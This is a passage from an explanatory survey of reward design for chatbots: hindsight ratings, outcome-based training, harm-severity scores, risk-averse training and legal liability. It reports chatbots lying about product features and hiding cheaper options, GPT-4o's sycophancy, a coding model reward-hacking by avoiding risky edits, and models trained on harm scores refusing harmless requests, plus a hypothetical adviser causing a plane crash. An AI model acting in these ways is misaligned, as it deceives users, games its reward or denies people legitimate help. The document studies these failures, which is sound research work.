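Liang and colleagues built three settings in which a chatbot advises a customer on products, restaurants or online courses. Each setting has ten categories, such as televisions and laptops for products. A scenario offers three options from one category, each with a price and eight features. Each feature is present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot sees all of this information, but the customer has to ask for it, though some versions show the customer the prices. The customer has one absolute requirement and, in some versions, also wants the lowest price.

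The true utility of his decision is 0 if he buys nothing and −1 if his choice fails the requirement. If it meets the requirement, the utility is

(lowest price among the options that meet it) / (price he paid).

In one published scenario, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution.

| Decision | Price | Resolution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438/1,860 = 0.77 |
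| Buy B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Buy C | $1,438 | 8K | 1,438/1,438 = 1 |
| Buy nothing | – | – | 0 |

(The score for B assumes that an unspecified feature counts as missing.) A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. One trained with hindsight correctly recommended C. The formula is crude because it deducts one point for a wrong purchase whether the customer loses $50 or $5,000.

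The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the main runs, a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer, predicted the outcomes and rated the service. It compared conversations at two stores and selected the more satisfactory one. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each setting, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and generated another 1,200 examples for testing.

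For the "RLHF" chatbots, the judge chose right after the conversation. With partial hindsight, it first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement, and with oracle hindsight it received full information. The researchers then trained the chatbots on the comparisons, using a reward model and PPO or using DPO directly. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with the five-point satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

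| Training | What the judge saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, with outcomes from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement. The customers were still almost perfectly satisfied. Satisfaction rose and utility fell as PPO training on immediate ratings continued, which is what the amplification theorem predicts for a biased reward. Llama-3-8B showed the same divergence in the restaurant and course settings, and hindsight raised utility there too.

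The experiment in the last row tested whether hindsight needs a strong world model. Llama-2-7B predicted outcomes less accurately than the 70-billion-parameter model, but training on its predictions still gave positive utility.

A chatbot trained with partial hindsight can also mislead customers about the options they don't buy. In one scenario, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which both option A ($950) and option B ($770) had. The chatbot said that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. His utility was 770/950 = 0.81, but he had no reason to complain because he learned only about the dishwasher he bought. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices or other options.

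### The study with 200 people

For the user study, the researchers recruited 200 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They tested two versions of Llama-3-8B in ten shopping scenarios. Both were trained with DPO, one on immediate ratings and the other with partial hindsight. Ten people tried each chatbot in each scenario, so each chatbot had 100 users.

Participants received a requirement, asked about the feature or the price, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is calculated from those returns.

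| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The differences in later ratings, utility and regret are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.00005 or lower. The tests treat the 100 users of each chatbot as independent, but each group saw pre-generated replies from only ten scenarios, so the p-values overstate how certain the results are for new products. Participants also earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work and spent none of their own money, and the study measured regret by whether they returned a hypothetical television.

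The first row is the most informative about human ratings. People rated the two chatbots almost equally and didn't prefer the misleading one. Their ratings of the misleading chatbot had no significant correlation with true utility (p = 0.47). These people's ratings might have been a poor training signal while rewarding deception less strongly than the simulated judge did.

### Transfer to other tests

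Liang and colleagues also tested chatbots they had trained only on shopping. The chatbot trained with hindsight was more accurate on TruthfulQA than the one trained on immediate ratings. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on two other benchmarks, TrustLLM and HaluEval.

| Test | Before training | Immediate ratings | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM: accuracy on hallucination tests | 44% | 43% | 50% |
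| TrustLLM: change in answers when the user's preference changes (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| TrustLLM: refusal of privacy-sensitive requests | 62% | 58% | 71% |
| HaluEval: question answering | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval: dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| HaluEval: summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |

Hindsight did best in every row, which is surprising because it was trained only on sales conversations. But in three of the six rows it gained only one or two points over the untrained model, and the results have no error margins. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations in answers it is shown, so a higher score doesn't mean the model makes fewer false statements itself.

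### What the simulated judge could not see

The main comparison is well controlled in that both kinds of chatbot had the same starting model, task and algorithm, and only the judge's information differed. But no human ratings went into training, so the results for the "RLHF" chatbots show the effect of training on a language model's imitation of a customer's first impression.

To check how well the simulation imitated people, the researchers showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The majority preferred the same store as the simulated judge in all ten, and the simulated customer's actions matched people's 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten is consistent with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%.

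A more serious limitation is that the judge never saw the attribute table. A company training a shopping chatbot has the table and could show it to its raters, who would then know without waiting for a purchase that B's resolution was unspecified. It could also score the chatbot's statements against the table, as in the experiments on truth. Liang and colleagues tested neither option, so part of hindsight's advantage may come simply from giving the rater the facts.

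The method also keeps pairwise preferences, so the experiment supports making ratings better informed rather than abandoning them. A satisfied customer's rating still doesn't account for harm to other people.

### Ratings from people who have acted

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A classifier flagged conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs or hand over moral judgments and personal decisions to the chatbot. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

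Users' approval ratings fell well below average when they had handed Claude a decision and acted on it by sending messages it drafted, often to partners or relatives. Many later regretted sending them. Ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory. Most of these users still held the belief, even though some had ended relationships or lost money over it.

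Hindsight therefore corrects a rating only if the person recognises what went wrong. In the shopping experiment, the researchers told buyers whether the television had 8K resolution, but nobody gave these users comparable information. The classifier's method also partly produced the pattern, because it often relied on expressions of regret to identify people who had acted. Since each rating covers a whole conversation, the data can't show how the same person would have rated a better answer.

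Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model favours such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected answers with a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection barely changed the share of problematic answers. The preference model was less biased towards them than raw thumbs-up data would suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

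### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave raw user ratings a larger role in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout ran from April 24 to 25. On April 27, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

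The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers.

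Before release, the update's results on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and in A/B tests, the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

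The update as a whole very probably caused the sycophancy, because the problem arrived with it and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the restored version as more balanced. The role of the thumbs-up reward is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change "may have played a part", but it publishes no measurements. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without them and measure sycophancy in both versions. The changes had looked beneficial individually, but tests that didn't measure sycophancy could easily have missed it.

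The case also doesn't compare RLHF with an alternative. The old version learned from user ratings too, among other signals, and nobody trained a version on truth or consequences. Still, this one case is enough to disprove the rule that a model is safe to release if users in an A/B test like it.

OpenAI initially blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Later that year, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company was improving how it measured long-term usefulness and also looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are one consequence of a chatbot's answers, but people may also return because it flatters them.

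### Training on outcomes that have happened

Some recent projects train on real events instead of simulated outcomes. Forecasting is the easiest case because the answer eventually becomes public. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a daily cycle. Each evening the system issues 500 questions about the next day, such as whether Dallas will reach a certain temperature. The model searches the web and states a probability. A day later the system looks up the outcome and grades the forecast by its Brier score, which Damani and colleagues also used to grade stated confidence. GRPO then compares four forecasts for each question.

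After eight days, three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were generally more accurate and better calibrated on a common set of 500 questions. Over five days of observation, Han and colleagues discarded about 36% of the questions because no outcome could be retrieved at the scheduled time. The models could also read prediction markets, so they may have improved partly by copying other people's forecasts. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a similar project, improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B by 27% and halved its calibration error.

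Advice, unlike a weather forecast, is meant to change what it is about, namely what people do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on the responses of real users. Programmers usually react within an hour of a suggested edit, and Cursor can release a new version of the model every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

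Training on real outcomes didn't prevent reward hacking. Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor had to change the reward. An edit that stays in the code may also contain a bug that nobody has noticed, much as a user may never notice that one of their beliefs is false.

Delayed consequences are harder to learn from. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had models buy stock for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. If a delivery to a restaurant fell short, the restaurant reduced its orders weeks later. They trained Qwen3.8-27B by having it continue from recorded mornings in earlier runs, then tested it on a business it hadn't seen. The share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose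 by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the true effect could be zero. The model protected customers from shortages more consistently, but it still kept too little stock and had to pay for emergency supplies.

These four projects report gains over an earlier version of the same model, so they don't show that training on outcomes beats RLHF. None of them trains on what happened to people who took a chatbot's personal advice. To do that, a developer would need to know how each person would have fared without the advice, and a thumbs-up rating doesn't measure this.

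A randomised trial can estimate this on average. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran one with 2,302 people in the UK for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but they had no lasting gain in well-being two to three weeks afterwards. A similar trial could compare two trained chatbots, but it would be a very slow way to reward individual answers. Each person gives one noisy result after several weeks, while a single GRPO step may need dozens of scores for the same question.

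## Controlled and production comparisons of harm-severity rewards

A harm-severity reward relies on an estimate, because a developer can't wait weeks to find out whether an answer hurt someone. A judge model reads each answer and rates the harm it could do. OpenAI used such a reward to train GPT-5, which gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to refuse dangerous requests. That comparison doesn't test the reward against RLHF. In an older OpenAI experiment with human ratings, the model trained on them was the safest but refused harmless requests most often.

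### Building a harm score

Developers usually start with a content policy, which sets out what the model may and may not produce. The reward model in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) takes this policy and the conversation as input. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and a score from 0 to 1 for the severity of any violation.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) has the judge rate severity on five levels: negligible harm, petty and reversible wrongdoing, serious non-violent crime or harm to identifiable people, violence or large-scale harm, and catastrophe. The judge rates only what the answer would enable, so a refusal gets the lowest rating however harmful the request. For harmful requests, *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) uses a simpler scheme that gives unsafe answers −1 and safe answers 0.6. It leaves out helpfulness when scoring the safe answers, to give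 the model less opportunity to exploit the judge's preferences.

A model trained only on a harm score can learn to refuse everything, because a refusal does no harm. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* when they trained a small model only on harmful requests. The reward soon levelled off, the answers became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), training on the harm score alone also made the smallest model refuse almost everything, although larger models still improved. Most developers therefore combine the harm score with a measure of usefulness.

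### Four ways to combine harm and usefulness

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal parked cars, and a judge rates three answers from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and safety (s). The table compares three rules for combining the ratings.

| Answer | h | s | Subtraction: h − 0.5(1 − s) | Limit: s must be at least 0.8 | Multiplication: h · s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed guide | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 | Not allowed | 0.36 |
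| Overview, with advice for car owners | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under subtraction, the guide scores higher than the overview whenever the weight on harm is below two thirds. Under multiplication, the guide scores 0.36, which is lower than the overview. Multiplying helpfulness h by safety s is the same as subtracting h(1 − s) from h, so the penalty for a given amount of harm grows with the helpfulness of the answer. But multiplication doesn't enforce a limit on harm. An answer rated 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety would score 0.60, which is higher than the overview.

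Poorly chosen reward weights can make training unstable. In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), the reward includes a penalty for refusing harmless requests. When that penalty had about the same weight as safety, the model swung between refusing too much and giving unsafe answers.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared subtracting a weighted harm score from the reward with setting a limit on average harm. The limit method adjusts the weight on harm during training, raising it while average harm is above the limit and lowering it when the average falls below. For the subtraction method, the paper tested seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and GPT-4 judged even the moderate weights worse than the limit.

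The same study included a run of ordinary RLHF, in which annotators gave one overall preference between answers instead of judging helpfulness and harm separately. The model became clearly more helpful, but its safety improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The annotators also agreed less often about overall preference (61.7%) than about helpfulness (69.0%) or safety (66.5%). People supplied the labels for both methods, so this is evidence for asking raters two questions instead of one.

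A model can meet a limit on average cost while still giving unsafe answers, because very safe answers offset them. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a very safe answer with a cost of −10 and an unsafe one with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes a limit of zero. The paper instead penalises max(cost, 0), which gives no credit for being safer than necessary. On Llama-3.2-3B, this method made 91.5% of answers safe, compared with 76.7% for Safe RLHF, as graded by the same cost model that supplied the training signal. GPT-4, grading a largely different set of prompts, rated 68.6% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 45.9% for Safe RLHF.

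A fourth option is to give bad scores extra weight. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, doubled every negative harmlessness score and replaced every positive score r with log(1 + r), so −2 became −4 and +2 became 1.1. They then added the helpfulness score. Against a model trained on a plain sum of the two scores, the model trained this way won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that weren't ties and 52% of the helpfulness ones. But more than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, and both scores came from reward models trained on human preferences.

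### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI trained o3 to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

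Safe-completion training grades the answer instead of the request. The model first learns by imitation to choose between a full answer, a partial answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward h · s. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline answer. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked or helps in some other way, such as by explaining a refusal and suggesting something safe. If h only measured whether the answer did what the user asked, a refusal would score near zero even when refusing was right.

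OpenAI also rewrote its rules on wrongdoing. It now judges answers by whether they would make a crime materially easier, rather than by whether the user was asking for advice on committing one, so the model may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars.

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had a setup similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe-completions. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in architecture, data and general ability.

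The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and 67% of the prompts concerned illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by intent, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the safe answers from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. Dual-use prompts could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

| Intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | GPT-5 compared with o3: safety | GPT-5 compared with o3: helpfulness |
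|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts partly reflects how helpfulness is scored. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice 2, and a refusal with useful alternatives 3. Safe-completion training rewards adding such advice or alternatives, so a gain of one point may mean only that the model refuses more constructively. The controlled model also became slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

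They graded severity on a separate four-level scale that combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less severe. The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological weapons, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

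Human reviewers then compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, with three to five reviewers judging each pair. They didn't see OpenAI's content policy.

| Human judgment | Controlled: refusals | Controlled: safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
| Average safety, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

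Safe-completions reduced the share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe by 33% in the controlled comparison and by 50% in the production comparison. The gain in average safety in the controlled comparison was small but statistically significant. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

This is good evidence that safe-completions beat refusal training. Yuan and colleagues didn't train a model for safety on human comparisons, so there is no evidence here that safe-completions beat RLHF. They also changed the imitation stage and the reward together in the controlled experiment, so it can't show how much multiplication contributed or whether subtraction would have worked as well.

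Outside tests suggest the problem is far from solved. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same tasks and scored them by multiplying safety and helpfulness. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first with 0.56 out of 1, though no model can be very helpful on the malicious versions without being unsafe. On dual-use prompts, general answers that stayed on the risky topic were often unsafe even without step-by-step instructions. Answers that helped with a safer task instead were unsafe much less often. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which includes images, the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions, averaging only 7.9%.

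### Rule Based Rewards and human safety ratings

OpenAI had earlier compared an automated safety score with human ratings. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a content policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "Response contains a short apology" or that it criticises the user's morals. A judge model estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true, and the training score is

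total reward = preference reward + Σ w_i · φ_i.

The researchers chose the weights w_i so that the total ranked sample answers in the intended order. For a request that the model should refuse, a polite refusal had to rank above a preachy one, and both above compliance. They needed only 518 hand-labelled answers, which they used to refine the judge's instructions. The rules check for forbidden content and style, but they don't grade how much harm an answer could do.

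All three models in the comparison learned from human ratings of helpfulness. One had no safety training beyond that. The second also learned from experienced annotators' ratings of four answers to each of about 6,700 safety-related prompts. The third was trained using the rules. The table shows results from the researchers' own blind evaluation and from two public sets of prompts, WildChat (unsafe requests) and XSTest (harmless requests that sound dangerous).

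| Training | Researchers: answers not unsafe | Researchers: harmless requests not refused | WildChat: answers not unsafe | XSTest: requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns into an F1 score, which gives safety and willingness to answer equal weight. The model trained with rules scores 97.1, and the one trained on human ratings scores 91.7. But an unsafe answer may be much worse than a needless refusal. On the public sets, the model trained on human ratings had a rate of unsafe answers 3.8 points lower and a rate of needless refusals 4 points higher. With equal numbers of both kinds of request, it would therefore do better overall if an unsafe answer counted as more than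 about 5% worse than a needless refusal.

The quality of the human data also mattered. In the first run, the model refused every harmless request in the test because the data had too few comparisons in which annotators ranked a refusal low. The researchers fixed the data before the final comparison, and improving it further might have narrowed the gap. When they instead added the rules to the reward model trained on human safety ratings, needless refusals fell by 16%.

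The rules supplemented the preference reward. In a version that scored safety-related prompts by the rules alone, the model refused slightly more harmless requests. Kim and colleagues similarly kept a preference reward for harmless prompts but used an automated harm score for harmful ones. They report that this balanced safety and willingness to answer better than using the preference reward for all prompts. Both studies support using both a preference reward and a separate safety score.

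### The worst share of outcomes

Most of these methods maximise an average, which can hide rare disasters. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over only the worst share of outcomes. For a share α,

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α],

where q_α is the reward that marks off the worst share α of outcomes.

If one model scores +1 on nine answers and −5 on the tenth, and another scores 0.3 on all ten, training on the average favours the first, which averages 0.4 compared with 0.3. Training on CVaR, the average over the worst answers, favours the second. Over the worst 20%, the first model averages (−5 + 1)/2 = −2, while the second still averages 0.3.

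Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained small models this way. They began with all the answers in each batch and gradually discarded the highest-scoring ones until only a fixed share of the lowest-scoring remained. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. The table shows average scores (higher is better) on the worst prompts.

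| Task | Model | Training on the average | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Comments (Jigsaw) | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Comments (RealToxicityPrompts) | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse training did better in every row, but it slightly raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. On film reviews, perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. The results in the first row varied a lot between the three training runs, and GPT-J had only one run.

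Chaudhary and colleagues call the model trained on the average score "RLHF", but both methods used an existing reward model for the task. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the same score, not harm with human preferences. The task, making toxic comments polite, is also much easier than preventing serious harm.

Making bad outputs rarer probably requires giving up some average reward. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives a short argument that this is so when training uses a KL penalty. Under the penalty, even the best policy has some chance of producing a bad output. Among the policies that tie for the highest average reward, one has the fewest bad outputs, and any policy with fewer still must have a lower average.

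A method that learns from sampled answers also tends to miss very rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million times, a batch of 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of containing one. At that rate, a chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day would give about 100 dangerous ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a way to estimate such small probabilities, but so far only for single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

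### Harm to third parties

OpenAI's safety score partly protects outsiders because the content policy forbids help with crimes against them. But the score measures compliance with the policy, not the damage. A definite violation can score 0 whether it helps someone steal a pair of earphones or poison a town's water supply, and CVaR can't recover that difference from the scores. The four-level severity scale separates such cases, but Yuan and colleagues used it to evaluate their models, not to train them.

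These scores also miss small harms that add up. Suppose a chatbot helps people write unfounded complaints to their local council, and each complaint takes an official ten minutes to handle. A judge would reasonably call the harm from any one complaint negligible and give it full marks for safety. But a million complaints would take officials about 167,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 90 people.

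A score measured in hours or dollars would count this harm correctly, because the average harm per answer times the number of answers is the total harm. Rounding each small harm down to zero makes the total zero. But even a score in hours would miss effects that appear only when there are many answers, such as officials no longer being able to find the genuine complaints.

Including harms of known size can give a severity scale real units. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) does this by comparing harms such as disabling a hospital's patient monitors for an hour with four quantified consequences. It uses the scale to study how models behave but doesn't train them on it.

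No training study from 2025 or 2026 appears to put a direct price on harm to third parties and use it as the reward. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes training in terms of "social welfare", but uses the phrase to mean the score of a second, more trusted reward model. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated externalities but didn't train a language model on them.

Such a price would also have to depend on the size of the audience. Suppose the supplement advertisement led 1% of readers with diabetes to stop their treatment. One person would stop if 100 readers with diabetes saw it, and 50,000 would stop if five million did.

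## Legal proposals and studies of legal judgment

Courts regularly award damages for injuries, including injuries to people who had no dealings with whoever hurt them. A developer could use the size of those awards in training. If a reader with diabetes might win damages over the supplement advertisement, the training score could fall by her expected award. Researchers have proposed several ways to use law in training, and have tested whether language models judge carelessness as ordinary people do. None of these studies trained a model on estimated liability, so they can't show whether this training would work better than RLHF.

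### The case for using law

Kolt and colleagues argue that most models learn to follow company policies or to satisfy individual users, and that the public has little say in either. Legislatures and courts, at least in democracies, make rules in public and have to weigh competing interests. A developer who used those rules would not have to decide alone how to weigh, for example, a seller's profit against a reader's health.

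Law also has many worked examples. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) describes how a judge might handle a slip-and-fall claim. The judge looks for a pattern in earlier cases and extends it to the new facts. If the earlier cases support more than one answer, she chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy. She then gives her reasons, which guide later judges. The principles that AI companies write for their models come with far fewer examples. Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules explain the principle "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios.

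The third argument is that RLHF protects outsiders only if the raters happen to think of them. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm others, as Rane (2024) explains in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, John Nay imagines an AI adviser whose client has told it to maximise her wealth at retirement. The adviser bets against certain shares and then causes a plane crash that lowers their price. A client who saw only her balance might rate the adviser highly.

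Kolt and colleagues see law as a minimum standard that complements other methods, because much bad behaviour is legal. A chatbot can flatter its users or give them useless advice without breaking any law. Lawmakers also write many rules expecting only partial enforcement, and most people would accept a driver speeding in a medical emergency, so a model that never broke a rule might be stricter than anyone intended. Some laws are deeply unjust, and Kolt and colleagues say a well-aligned model would refuse to follow one that supported slavery or genocide.

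They also distinguish obeying the law from avoiding liability. They would like a model to treat law as a standard for its own conduct, and one way to do this is to hold it to the rules that would apply to a person who did the same thing. A false claim that a supplement cures diabetes would then count against the model whether or not anyone sued, while a liability score would penalize the claim only by as much as it is likely to cost.

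### From court opinions to a reward

Kolt and colleagues list several ways developers could use law in training and deploying models. They could add statutes and court opinions to the text a model first learns from, or base the written principles used in later training on legal rules. They could also put legal instructions in the system prompt, filter out unlawful requests and answers, or require a model to get the same approvals as a person before it uses a medical database. Developers already do some of this. For example, Anthropic's 2023 principles for Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

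The options differ in cost and in how easily a developer can update them when the law changes. Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes, while changing a reward may mean training the model again. Developers also lack good measures of whether a model obeys the law, because most existing tests check whether it can do legal work, such as passing a bar exam. Kolt and colleagues want tests of whether a model obeys the law while doing something else, for example whether it commits fraud when it writes an advertisement. They would also give outside researchers access to the rules and system prompts that companies use, and set up a system for reporting incidents in which a model broke the law.

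In January 2023, Nay made a more specific proposal, which he called reinforcement learning with legal feedback. He started with more than 18,000 US court opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, which is the duty of someone such as a trustee or investment adviser to act in a client's interests. He kept the 1,000 that discussed the duty most and had a language model break each one into steps. Each step described a situation, an action and the court's view of the action, labelled positive, negative or unsure. One example labelled negative involved a bank that had left members of its pension plan in expensive funds when cheaper versions of the same funds were available.

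Nay discarded the opinions that the model classified as uninformative, which left just over 500. He then took only the steps labelled positive or negative and tested whether models could predict the label from the situation and the action.

| OpenAI model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 78% |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% |
| curie (2020) | 27% |

Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. The oldest model could score lower partly because it could also answer "unsure", which was never correct in this test.

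The 78% score is weaker evidence than it appears because text-davinci-003 also produced the labels, so the score partly measures the model's consistency with its own output. At the time, paralegals had not finished checking the labels against the court opinions. Some steps in the pension case describe only what the plaintiffs alleged, so a negative label may sometimes reflect an allegation rather than a finding.

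Nay suggested using such labels as rewards but did not train a model on them. The labels would not have given him a liability score anyway, because they record whether a court disapproved but not how much anyone had to pay. Fiduciary duty also mainly protects the client, so a developer would need the law of negligence to protect the readers of an advertisement.

### Negligence, strict liability and causation

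A defendant is negligent if he fails to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Rane stresses that this is not the same as the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. The Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, gives one way of deciding how much care is reasonable. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P · L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. If the precaution reduces the risk without removing it, B has to be compared with the reduction in expected harm.

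Suppose each copy of an advertisement for the supplement has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10,000 injury, because a reader with diabetes may stop treatment. The expected harm is 0.001 × $10,000 = $10 per copy. A prominent warning to continue treatment would cut the chance to 0.02% and the expected harm to $2, but would cost the seller $4 per copy in lost sales. Since $4 is less than the $8 reduction in expected harm, leaving out the warning is negligent under the formula. If the warning cost $9, leaving it out would not be negligent, and injured readers would bear their own losses.

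Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm he causes even if he was careful. American courts apply this rule to some defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The table compares the two rules, assuming that every injured reader brings a successful claim.

| | Cost of the warning | Expected harm | Expected liability for negligence | Expected strict liability |
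|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | $0 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Prominent warning | $4 | $2 | $0 | $2 |

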